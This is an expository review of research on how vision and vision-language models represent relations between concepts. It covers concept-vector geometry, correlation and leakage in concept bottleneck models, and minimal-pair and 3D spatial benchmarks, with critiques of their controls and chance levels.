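For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues use a different argument, which allows such an extra component. They compare three images, the first of which shares the location of its objects with the second and the relation between its objects with the third, so it ought to be somewhat similar to both. Their objective pulls each image towards the true captions among a set of three and pushes it away from the false ones just as hard. All three captions are true of the first image. Each caption that is true of the second is false of the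 third, and the reverse, so the second and third images shift in exactly opposite directions, and the first can't move towards one without moving away from the other.

This also depends on the objective. The team shows that giving the captions different weights doesn't help, as long as false captions repel as strongly as true ones attract. If false captions had no effect and the three captions were at right angles, the first image could be closer to both other images.

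Negation is a simpler case. Kang and colleagues derive that the vector for "not a cat" must point opposite to the vector for "a cat". Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" are exactly as similar as "a cat" and "a dog". But the team requires the negated captions to be more similar than the originals, because most things are neither cats nor dogs and both negated captions fit them.

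Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining can't repair CLIP and that any solution must stop reducing an image or caption to one unit vector. Their proofs support this for spaces that optimise the objectives they describe, but not for every possible space of unit vectors. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou state the result without this qualification.

Their measurements suggest that real encoders are not purely additive either. On clean photographs of two objects, a linear probe on part of the pooled image vector told left from right with accuracy between 0.77 and 0.99 across ten encoders, although the encoders' own scores for captions were at chance. A plain sum of object vectors would not have contained this left-right information.

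## Experiments on images with labelled concepts

Some image datasets list which concepts appear in each picture. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a trained network represents two concepts as related when they often appear together, but the labels contain little information about spatial arrangement or cause.

Raman and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2024, using vectors from TCAV (2017) and the concept embedding model (2022). Their results may not apply to later concept-based models.

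### Comparing sets of concept vectors

Two separately trained networks may use different internal coordinates, so there is little point in comparing the vector for "grey wings" in one network with its counterpart in the other. Raman and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each concept *i*, they find the *t* concepts whose vectors lie closest to its own, a set they write as N(**v**ᵢ). The distance between two sets of vectors, *B* and *B*′, for the same *k* concepts is then

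δ(*B*, *B*′) = 1 − (1/*k*) Σᵢ |N(**v**ᵢ) ∩ N(**v**′ᵢ)| / *t*

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "grey wings" are "grey tail", "grey back" and "white belly" in one training run, and "grey tail", "grey back" and "black bill" in the next. The runs share two of the three neighbours, so this concept contributes 2/3 to the sum. If six of ten concepts keep all three neighbours and the other four keep one each, the average overlap is (6 × 1 + 4 × 1/3)/10 = 0.73, and the distance is 0.27.

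The team builds four measures from this distance, each running from 0 to 1:

- Stability is the average overlap between two runs of the same method with different random seeds.
- Robustness is the overlap between vectors from the original data and vectors from slightly altered data. The team flipped 1% of the concept labels and added noise to the pixels.
- Responsiveness is the distance, not the overlap, after the team replaced the pixels and labels with random values. A good method should find different relations once the real ones are gone.
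- Faithfulness is the overlap with a reference set of vectors, which describe how each concept bears on the model's answers. It has nothing to do with whether an explanation is faithful in the usual sense, so it is called Raman faithfulness below.

Besides TCAV and the concept embedding model, the team tested Concept2Vec, which adapts a method for learning word vectors. It learns only from which labels occur together and uses no images. Their ground truth was the "label basis", in which each concept's vector is its list of ones and zeros in the training labels.

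The experiments used four datasets: handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour; dSprites, which contains simple shapes that vary in size, position and orientation; bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes; and chest x-rays with 13 labelled findings.

### Results on digits, birds and x-rays

On the coloured digits, each digit's nearest neighbour should be its colour, and each colour's nearest neighbour should be its digit. TCAV, Concept2Vec and the label basis matched every pair. The concept embedding model matched 87% of concepts on average, with a spread of 19 percentage points. Raman and colleagues present this as a surprising failure in a very simple setting. But they ran three seeds, and two perfect runs plus one at 60% would produce that mean and spread. The result may therefore reflect an occasional bad run more than a consistent failure to link digits with colours.

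The results on birds and x-rays were much worse. The bottom row of the table gives the overlap expected from random neighbours, *t*/(*k* − 1). With *t* = 3, this is 3/111 for the birds and 3/12 for the x-rays.

| Vectors | Birds: stability | Birds: robustness | Birds: Raman faithfulness | X-rays: stability | X-rays: robustness | X-rays: Raman faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
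| Concept embedding model | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Concept2Vec | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Label basis | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Random neighbours | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the bird images, two runs of the concept embedding model agreed on which concepts were neighbours no more often than expected by chance, and TCAV did no better. On the x-rays, TCAV's stability and robustness were again at about chance level, while the concept embedding model's were moderately above chance.

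Responsiveness is uninformative here. Every method scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the birds and between 0.73 and 0.79 on the x-rays. Random neighbours would score 0.97 and 0.75, because neighbours that change with every run also change when the data become random.

On dSprites, where concepts are only weakly correlated, the label basis scored 0.19 for robustness, below TCAV's 0.40, although the team had intended it as an upper bound. With so little co-occurrence in the data, a small amount of noise is enough to rearrange the label basis's neighbours.

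### What the scores say about relations

The label basis records which concepts occur together, and a model can reasonably depart from it. "Black wings" and "white wings" are both wing colours, so a model might sensibly place them close together. But they rarely occur on the same bird, so the comparison would count their closeness as an error. The comparison also doesn't distinguish concepts that exclude each other from concepts that have little to do with each other.

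Raman faithfulness is close to another measure of co-occurrence, even though its reference vectors come from a model's predictions. For each species, the measure adds up the predicted probability of that species over all images with the concept, then subtracts the sum over all images without it. The two sums add up to the same total for every concept, so differences between concepts depend only on the images that have them. If the model is accurate, the sum over those images is roughly the number of images of the species that show the concept. Two concepts therefore count as similar if the same species have them. On the x-rays, the model predicted only whether the patient had no condition at all, so two findings would look similar largely because they were equally common.

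TCAV's perfect score on the digits does not show that the network has learned two concepts and linked them. Every image that contains a 2 also contains the colour that goes with 2, so the example sets for the two concepts are identical. Because TCAV trains its classifiers on those sets, the resulting vectors should be close together. Even so, the match was fragile, as TCAV's robustness on the digits was only 0.12.

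TCAV's instability on the bird images may come partly from how the team ran it. They trained each vector by comparing a concept with three randomly chosen reference concepts, whereas the original TCAV procedure repeats the training many times with new random images.

It is unclear whether the distance between vectors matters for the concept embedding model. Its second stage has separate weights for each concept's vector, so it can use "grey wings" and "grey tail" together even if their vectors are far apart. The team's own results suggest that the model does use relations, since its accuracy on both concepts and the final answer rose when each digit appeared more often in its usual colour. Unstable neighbours also don't imply poor detection. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that concept embedding models predicted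 bird attributes with about 96% accuracy.

The quality of the labels limits all of these tests. *Measuring What Matters* surveys 123 papers on concept-based models and finds that 72 of them use the bird dataset, whose labels contain errors, subjective judgements and parts marked "not visible". In the x-ray dataset, many findings are not mentioned in the notes. If these are labelled "absent", two findings could look related because doctors tend to write about them together.

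On the most cautious reading, the experiment shows that the geometry of these vectors is a poor guide to how concepts relate. It is weaker evidence that the networks have not learned the relations.

### Using known relations to fill in missing concepts

Raman and colleagues also tested whether relations are useful when an expert corrects some of a model's concepts. Their algorithm uses the corrections to estimate the remaining concepts:

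1. The expert supplies the true values of some concepts, such as the colours of a bird's wings, body and head.
2. For each remaining concept, the algorithm finds the *q* corrected concepts with the closest vectors. For "grey tail" and *q* = 2, these might be "grey wings" and "grey body".
3. It averages their true values. If both are present, the estimate for "grey tail" is 1, and if only one is, the estimate is 0.5.
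4. The second stage predicts the answer from the corrected and estimated values.

In the experiments, the team also mixed in the model's original prediction, giving it more influence where no corrected concept was similar.

The algorithm improved accuracy on the birds when it used distances from the label basis and the expert had corrected between 20% and 80% of the groups of concepts. When it used vectors from TCAV or the concept embedding model instead, it reduced accuracy by up to 10%. The label basis helped more when models had less training, and a model trained for 50 passes through the data did better with the label basis than one trained for 100 passes did without it.

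Results on the digits and shapes were broadly similar, but the team had to deliberately undertrain those models because fully trained ones were already perfect. On the chest x-rays, they could not train a model that benefited from corrections, possibly because they had cut the dataset to 4,000 images. The one medical dataset therefore provides no evidence that the algorithm works.

Two theorems support the method. Under the first, with enough training images, the label lists will probably give a close estimate of how often one concept is present when another is. The rarer the rarest pair of concepts is, the more images this takes, and the guarantee fails for pairs that never occur together, as is the case for some bird attributes. The second theorem limits how much accuracy the filled-in values can lose when the estimated rates are slightly wrong.

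These results show that co-occurrence helps fill gaps, but not that a network learned it, because the successful version takes co-occurrence directly from the table of training labels. The algorithm also copies values from neighbours, so it can use the fact that two concepts occur together but not the fact that one excludes the other. This limitation made little difference in the bird experiment, because the expert corrected whole groups of mutually exclusive attributes at once.

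### When one concept stands in for another

A network can also rely too heavily on a relation between concepts. If two concepts almost always occur together, it can learn to detect one and report both. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) tested this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* with computer-generated images of 3D shapes, controlling how often two shapes appeared together. They then evaluated the networks on images without that correlation.

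One pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). As the correlation between them increased, accuracy stayed high for the torus but dropped for the icosphere once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. When the two always appeared together in training, the network detected the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%.

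That score of 43.1% is close to what complete substitution would produce. Each image contained two to four of the six shapes. If those counts are equally common and no shape repeats within an image, any two shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of images. A network that reported an icosphere whenever the image contained a torus would be right 44% of the time. In several other pairs, one shape scored 43% to 47%, which suggests the same explanation.

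The network usually still learned the torus and the cone, perhaps because they have distinctive features. When the pair was cubes and spheres, it learned both poorly, with accuracies of 66% and 78%. Accuracy could also fall for concepts outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy for cylinders fell to 77%, although cylinders weren't correlated with either. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy for cylinders by 21 points but didn't help with cubes.

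Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. One network trained with a correlation of 0.89 seemed to have normal accuracy on test images with the same correlation. The team found the weakness by removing the icosphere from an image and checking whether the network still reported it, and by looking only at images that contained just one of the two shapes.

The second check also works on ordinary photographs, if some of them show one concept without the other. For the birds, accuracy on such images was lower when the attributes were strongly correlated. In a dataset of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough varied examples for the check. For one of those pairs, the numbers 1 and 2, removing the 1 from a sign hardly changed the network's output for either number, while removing the 2 changed both.

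Giving extra weight in training to images that show only one concept of the pair improved accuracy. At a correlation of 0.94, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 80.6% for icospheres and from 75.6% to 83.2% for cubes (paired with cones). This weighting cannot help if the concepts always occur together, because no image then shows only one of them.

With the coloured digits, a network that detected only colour would have one internal pattern for both "2" and the colour of 2, so the two vectors would be nearest neighbours. It would pass the test for having linked the concepts because it had failed to separate them. A test of the relation therefore needs to show separately that the network has both concepts, for example by using digits in the wrong colours.

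### Does a concept's prediction depend on the right part of the image?

Researchers call a concept prediction local if it depends on the part of the image where the concept appears. Heidemann and colleagues edited a photograph to remove a bird's bill and found that the network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of the three attributes, it did so even after they removed the whole head. They also describe a 2021 study by Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues, who mapped which pixels most affected each concept's prediction and found that the maps didn't correspond to anything meaningful. Such maps have known limitations. Raman and his co-authors summarise another of their studies, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?*, as showing that correlations can stop concept predictions from reflecting whether the concept is present.

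A prediction of this sort may not always be a mistake. A birdwatcher who recognises a crow from its body can infer that its bill is black without seeing it. A network may even learn to do this from its training labels, since a majority vote within each species gives every crow the label "black bill", whether or not the photograph shows the bill. The network can then predict the labels more accurately by recognising the species and predicting its usual features.

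A reader of the output will take "black bill" as an observation, because nothing shows that the concept detector inferred it. The algorithm for filling in missing concepts makes the same kind of inference, but in a separate step that a user can inspect or switch off.

### Leakage and corrections that do harm

A concept's prediction can be based on the wrong evidence (substitution) or carry information beyond the concept (leakage). Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the training objective, which requires each concept to be predictable from its own component of the bottleneck but allows that component to contain other information. In principle, a component could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

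They measured leakage by leaving some factors off the list of concepts and checking how much the bottleneck revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts did. In a dataset of 3D scenes, the bottleneck removed 18% of the uncertainty about unlisted factors that mattered for the answer, and 21% for a factor that was irrelevant to it. For concept embedding models, the figures were 16% and 41%. On the bird photographs, the figure was below 5% for every model.

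The effect on accuracy was far larger than one would expect from these percentages. In a dataset of objects moved by a robot arm, the listed concepts contained little information about the object's shape, and two models that restrict what passes through the bottleneck identified the shape only 24% of the time. The standard bottleneck model did so 99.9% of the time, so nearly all of its success must have come from information outside the concepts it was supposed to rely on.

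If a model's component for "grey wings" also contains information about the bill, the model has introduced a link that the data may not support. The oracle impurity score tests for this leakage by checking whether the representation of one concept predicts another better than the true labels would. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, representations with more robust neighbours had better impurity scores on most datasets.

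To solve this, Almudévar and colleagues propose an extra training goal: the concept's label alone should be enough to predict its component. This penalises anything else the component contains. At the strongest setting, measured leakage on the two artificial datasets fell to zero, and accuracy on shape fell to between 25% and 30%. On the birds, species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, while concept accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. They argue that the lost accuracy is not a real loss, because it depended on information the model was meant to exclude.

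They also found that, in a small artificial problem with four mutually exclusive classes, a bottleneck with a separate yes-or-no detector for each class often gave several classes a probability near 1 at once. A version that treated the classes as alternatives largely avoided this.

*Measuring What Matters* tests for leakage more simply, using generated pictures of fictional robots. Each robot is defined by body parts such as a square head or pointed feet, and a known rule sorts the robots into two types. The test rounds each model's predicted concept values, so 0.71 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so if accuracy drops, the model must have been using the exact numbers for something else.

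With concepts written by a language model, accuracy dropped by about as much as it did when the true values were supplied. Giving a standard bottleneck model the true value of every concept reduced its accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. With the concepts that the rule actually used, the same procedure raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. Whether corrections help therefore depends heavily on the choice of concepts.

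Leakage need not make corrections harmful. According to Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga has proposed two conditions under which leakage is benign in models that pass extra information to the second stage alongside the concepts. The first is that the extra channel contains all the information in the image that is relevant to the answer but missing from the listed concepts. The second is that information about each listed concept stays in that concept's own component.

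Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions are not enough. An invented example shows how correcting a concept can lower accuracy. Suppose a detector for one concept is wrong 10% of the time, and the extra channel carries a single bit, which is 1 if the right answer matches the detector's output and 0 if it is the opposite. The second stage can combine the two and always be right. If an expert then fixes the detector's errors but the bit stays the same, the final answer becomes wrong in those cases, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

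According to the theorem, the harm, measured by the squared size of the errors, can be arbitrarily large even if the condition on concept components holds exactly and the condition on the extra channel is as close to holding as one likes. Corrections can only change cases in which the detector was wrong, so if it is rarely wrong, they can make only a few answers worse.

An expert will usually correct only a few concepts, and Verghese and colleagues find that a model trained to do well when all its concepts are correct can still get worse when only some are corrected. They substantially reduced this harm in their experiments by adding a penalty whenever one more correction increased the error.

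### When the list of concepts is incomplete

In the experiments so far, an incomplete list of concepts mostly lowers accuracy or makes leakage more likely, but it can also leave out a relation that the model needs. In one of the robot experiments in *Measuring What Matters*, the rule depended on whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat, but the list contained only six specific types of foot and didn't show which of these were pointed. In testing, 40% of the robots had a type of foot absent from training, and every foot concept was false for them. Even with all concepts corrected, the standard model classified 77% of these robots correctly, against 92% of the others. With the general concept of pointed or flat feet on the list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

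The concept embedding model could in principle have recovered the missing category from the image. A probe trained on its vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointed feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. So the vectors contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a different form from the one the model had learned to use. The model had not learned "pointed" as a category that could include new types of foot.

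A person can also impose a wrong relation between a concept and the answer. In one experiment, the model was prevented from counting the presence of knees against one type of robot, although the true rule did so. This constraint removed most of the benefit of corrections, because knees were the concept the model most often got wrong. The accuracy figures without corrections gave little sign of this harm, since training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5% and accuracy before corrections even improved.

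The same benchmark includes a task in which separating concepts from the rule helped a great deal. The models had to decide whether a completed Sudoku was valid, with one concept for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are. When the models had to be 99% accurate but could decline uncertain cases, the standard bottleneck model answered for 80% of the boards and an ordinary network for 3%. The authors think this is because the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule at once. However, small errors add up when every concept has to be right. In blurrier images each concept detector was only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

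Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, try to detect a missing concept from the relations among the listed concepts. They illustrate the idea with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and keeps track of the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but going down into the Earth brings the traveller closer to both. Depth, which isn't on the traveller's list, disturbs the expected relation between the two distances.

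Formally, two known concepts and a third direction that the network has learned without labels are frustrated if the similarity between the concepts differs in sign from the product of their similarities to the third direction. If the two distances have a similarity of −0.4 with each other, and −0.5 and −0.6 with depth, the product is +0.3. Both distances fall as depth increases, which suggests that they should rise and fall together, but their similarity is negative. A pair's score is the size of its largest conflicting product, here 0.3, and a model's score is the average over all pairs.

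The unlabelled directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. Parisini and colleagues also weight the similarities by how strongly each direction affects the prediction of a separate classifier, mainly on inputs where that classifier is unsure. In 600 simulated datasets, this weighted score was higher when the team had built in frustration, while ordinary similarity did not reliably detect it. Frustration also made the bottleneck models less accurate and increased the difference between how their predicted concepts varied together and how the true concepts did. That difference directly measures relational error, at least for co-occurrence.

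The photograph test involved telling gulls from terns. White upperparts and a gull-like shape tended to occur together. A solid wing pattern tended to occur with white upperparts but without a gull-like shape, so the three were frustrated. When the team added the wing pattern to the list of concepts, frustration between the other two fell. They found the same in a test on sarcastic headlines.

Frustration is a mismatch with what one would expect from pairs of concepts, not a logical contradiction. Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another, so a model that represents them that way may be correct. The score is most useful as a hint that the list may be missing something relevant.

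The evidence from real data is also weak. Both tests gave *p* = 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, from ten repeats in which any two training sets shared eight-ninths of their examples. In both, the team chose the added concept because it frustrated the pair. Adding an unrelated third concept for comparison would show how much of the fall came from resolving the mismatch and how much from training on one more label.

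## Testing relations through model outputs

Image datasets with labelled concepts rarely record how things in a picture are arranged, so they can't show whether a model distinguishes "cup on table" from "table on cup". Researchers usually test this with minimal pairs, which differ only in the relation.

### One item from a minimal-pair test

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test of 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, as in "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". The model scores each caption against each photograph, giving four scores per item. The scores in this table are invented.

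| Caption | Photograph of a tree in a cart | Photograph of a cart in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| "the tree is in the shopping cart" | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| "the shopping cart is in the tree" | 0.30 | 0.28 |

A model passes on text if it picks the right caption for both photographs. This model does, because the right caption scores 0.31 against 0.30 for one photograph and 0.28 against 0.27 for the other. A model passes on images if it picks the right photograph for both captions. This model fails, because the caption about the cart in the tree scores 0.30 with the wrong photograph and only 0.28 with the right one. The group score requires a pass on both text and images, so the model fails this item.

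A model that scored at random would pass 25% of items on both the text test and the image test, since each requires two correct choices. It would pass the group test only when both true pairs outscored both false ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, or 16.7%. A bag-of-words model would score zero on all three tests because it gives both captions the same score with any photograph. It therefore can't pick a caption, and it ranks the same photograph higher for both captions.

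| | Text | Images | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Best score by any model | 38.0% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Bag of words | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Thrush and colleagues got the human figures by showing crowd workers one photograph and one caption at a time and asking whether they matched. CLIP's image score is well below chance because one photograph often scored higher than the other with both captions. The problem was worst when the two photographs came from the same series and looked alike, and most models had a group score of zero on those pairs.

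A model can fail an item for reasons other than misunderstanding a relation. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis of Winoground in which 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. Another 26 items test something other than relations, because the swap changes what the words mean, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Thrush and colleagues found that CLIP picked the right captions for 81% of these items, slightly more than people did, but for 23% of the 233 items with swapped verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs.

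### How text-only scorers solved earlier benchmarks

Winoground is small because experts assembled every item by hand. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead altered the captions of existing photographs, which gave them more than 50,000 test cases for their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). According to *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023), the model chooses between two captions in the attribute and relation tests and among five in the word-order tests, so guessing would be right 50% and 20% of the time, respectively. Common models usually beat guessing, but the paper describes their performance as far from satisfying. Yuksekgonul and colleagues described settings in which leading models behave like bags of words.

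Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, varied the photographs as well. Their What's Up benchmark includes photographs of the same dog under a table and on top of it. All 18 models they tested did poorly. One, a version of BLIP trained to answer questions about images, came close to human accuracy on a standard set of such questions but scored 56% on these tests. Kamath and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training data, because a popular collection of web images and captions contains little reliable information about spatial relations. Neither giving more weight to captions with prepositions nor extra training on their own data solved the problem.

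Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found a serious flaw in ARO and two similar benchmarks. Computer programs had generated the false captions, and many were absurd or ungrammatical. A model can reject "The grass is eating the horse", for example, without using the image, because the caption is false of almost any photograph. The team tested two text-only scorers, one rating plausibility and the other grammar. On nine of the ten tasks in these benchmarks, text-only scoring beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

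A model could do well on ARO just by learning what captions normally sound like, so this flaw casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. CLIP did badly even though learning this would have been enough. Winoground avoids the flaw because a text-only scorer gives the same caption the higher score for both photographs, so it can't pass any item.

Hsieh and colleagues built their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, by asking ChatGPT for fluent, sensible false captions and checking by hand that each was false of its photograph. They then balanced the items on plausibility and grammar together. For example, if the true caption was more plausible by some margin in 50 items and the false caption was more plausible by the same margin in 30, they discarded 20 of the 50. Both text-only scorers ended up at about 50%, the level of guessing. The balancing guarantees this only for those two scorers, and another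 text-only model might still exploit some pattern.

The results allow a direct comparison between concepts and relations.

| Change that makes the caption false | OpenAI's seven CLIP models | Best of all 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 91–94% | 97% | 100% |
| Replace an attribute | 79–84% | 88% | 99% |
| Replace a relation | 65–71% | 75% | 97% |
| Swap two objects | 57–65% | 67% | 99% |
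| Swap two attributes | 62–68% | 75% | 100% |

The same models that detected a wrong object more than 90% of the time detected a wrong relation only about two-thirds of the time. Insensitivity to word order can't fully explain this gap, because replacing a relation changes the words themselves, and a bag-of-words representation would still reflect the change. The models must also have been poor at connecting relation words with what the photograph showed.

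Yuksekgonul and colleagues had proposed adding false captions of this kind to the training data. Hsieh and colleagues found that this improved scores mostly on flawed tests, apparently because the models had learned to recognise badly written captions. Training with similar captions raised accuracy from 69% to 94% on swapped captions produced by the older programs, but only from 71% to 76% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions.

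### Controls for output tests

These benchmarks suggest four controls for anyone who tests relations through outputs.

- Run a text-only baseline, using both the model under test and simple scorers for plausibility and grammar. If they do well without the image, a good score says little about whether the model can see the relation.
- Make each caption true of one picture and false of another, as Winoground does. A model then gains nothing by preferring a caption for its wording. For relations without a direction, such as "next to", the test has to move the objects.
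- Balance the positions of the answers. If option A is right in 60% of the items, a model that always answers A scores 60%. Presenting every item in both orders removes this advantage. For true-or-false questions, half of the statements should be true.
- Work out the chance level for the scoring rule in use, along with the scores of simple strategies. A group score of 15% sounds like some ability, but random scoring gives 16.7%.

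### Three-dimensional relations in frontier models

A model can also use the image and still judge a relation from the wrong evidence. In a photograph, for example, the object that looks taller usually is taller, so a model that compares heights in the picture will mostly be right. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests for this with computer-generated scenes in which such shortcuts work exactly half the time.

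Each scene shows four to eight coloured blocks, balls, cylinders and cones on a flat floor. The model receives the picture and a statement about it, and answers true or false. The statements concern five relations: whether one object is closer to the camera than another, is taller than another, touches another, stands between two others, or would fit through the gap between two others. Each relation has a shortcut that uses only the flat picture. For "fits", the shortcut compares the widths of the object and the gap in pixels.

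In one scene, a pink cube 1.12 units wide would fit in the gap between a cylinder and a sphere, which is 1.85 units wide. The cube is nearer to the camera, so it looks far too big in the image, where it is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit. When shown a map of the same scene from above, all three answered that it would.

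Dan measures a model's reliance on the shortcut as its accuracy on items where the shortcut is right minus its accuracy on items where the shortcut is wrong. A model that used only the shortcut would have a gap of 100 points and an overall accuracy of 50%. These are the results for the 600 medium-difficulty items, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
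|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the statement alone | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Accuracy from the picture | 86% | 79% | 82% |
| Gap, all relations | 21 points | 35 points | 25 points |
| Gap, "fits" only | 32 points | 65 points | 45 points |
| Accuracy from coordinates, with exact definitions and no picture | 99% | 100% | 99.5% |

The last row shows that these models can apply all five relations almost perfectly when given coordinates. Most of their errors on "fits" therefore come from working out the layout from the picture. Five other models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B, scored at most 68% even with coordinates, so their difficulty goes beyond working out the layout.

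The gap varied a lot between relations. It was close to zero for "closer", although this shows only that the models didn't judge distance by how large an object appears. "Fits" is the most convincing case of reliance on a shortcut. GPT-5.5 was right on only 33% of the items where the pixel widths were misleading, and the gap remained after Dan adjusted for clutter, hidden objects and how close each item was to the borderline. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading items rose to 57%, and the gap for Opus 5.5 fell from 32 to 10 points.

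The large gaps for "between" and "touching" are harder to interpret. Whenever the "touching" shortcut wrongly suggested that two objects were apart, a third object hid the point of contact, so the picture may not contain enough information to answer. Part of the gap for "between" comes from a disagreement about what the word means. Dan counts an object as between two others only if it lies within 10 degrees of the line joining them, and the standard prompt doesn't include this rule. Even with exact coordinates, the models had gaps of 10 to 28 points on "between" that disappeared when the prompt included the rule. A model with a looser but reasonable idea of "between" would therefore lose points on this test. Without these two relations, the models' average gaps on the three difficulty levels ranged from 7 to 29 points.

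Dan collected no human answers for these pictures, so it is unknown how many people would misjudge the pink cube. Dan also asked the models to draw each scene from above, which allows an indirect comparison with people. Dan measured how far the drawings corrected the picture's compression of depth, from 0 for a copy of the picture to 1 for the true layout. Opus 5.5 scored about 0.6, GPT-5.5 between 0 and 0.12, and Gemini between 0.07 and 0.37. By Dan's reading of earlier research, people judging the shapes of objects in real scenes with one eye score about 0.5. A perfect score is therefore probably the wrong standard for human-like perception, though it may be right for a robot that has to fit through a doorway.

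### Relations as rules in reasoning models

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests the ability to work out that a relation such as "above" matters, which is different from recognising that one object is above another. It uses puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to new grids. In a puzzle about "above and below", for instance, the rule might be to recolour every object above a reference object.

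The team wrote a program that builds puzzles from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They generated 100 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. They reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of them. An independent annotator matched 96.75% of the puzzles to the intended concept. The models received the grids as rows of text, so these results concern reasoning rather than vision.

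The team tested eight open-weight reasoning models. These are the results for the strongest two, with the remaining concepts omitted.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 83% | 80% |
| Above and below | 73% | 75% |
| Top and bottom (2D) | 66% | 74% |
| Inside and outside | 58% | 61% |
| Order | 40% | 28% |
| Same and different | 36% | 44% |
| Count | 33% | 28% |
| All 16 concepts | 63% | 58% |

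Both models did better on position than on comparing objects. "Order" puzzles often require rearranging objects by height or size, which involves many comparisons at once. The low counting scores may be partly due to the answer format, because the answer has to be drawn as coloured bars over the grid, which may be unfamiliar.

An answer counts as correct only if every cell of the grid is right. A model that picks out the objects above the reference but moves them one cell too far gets no credit, so the 73% for "above and below" may underestimate how often the model got that relation right.

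Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had either found the right rule for each puzzle or found none, the two figures would have been about the same. If its correct answers had been spread at random over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. It seems to have often found a rule that worked for only some grids, or applied the right rule unreliably. Most of the puzzles were solvable, since at least one model solved each of the ten grids in 69% of them.

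A much smaller model, with about 18 million parameters, did better with more examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained it on the puzzles' own examples, and it solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles with three examples per puzzle and in 58% with 24. The reasoning models saw only three examples and had no training on these puzzles, so comparing them with the smaller model isn't fair. Still, the smaller model's improvement suggests that three examples often leave a learner with only part of the rule.

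The study reports no human scores on the new puzzles and excludes closed models, so it doesn't show how people or the strongest systems would do. The models it tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles, compared with 31% on the new ones. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training.

### Where relational failure has shrunk

The newer benchmarks use different items and scoring from Winoground and SugarCrepe, so comparing scores across them doesn't directly measure progress. The best evidence of progress compares two generations of one model family on the same puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 14% of the test grids for "above and below", while the newer but slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B solved 73%. For "order", the figures were 1% and 40%.

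Frontier models also do well on everyday photographs. Dan gave his three models 600 questions from the CV-Bench benchmark about which of two objects is closer to the camera, and they answered 95% to 98% correctly. On another 600, about which of two objects is closer to a third, they answered 90% to 95% correctly.

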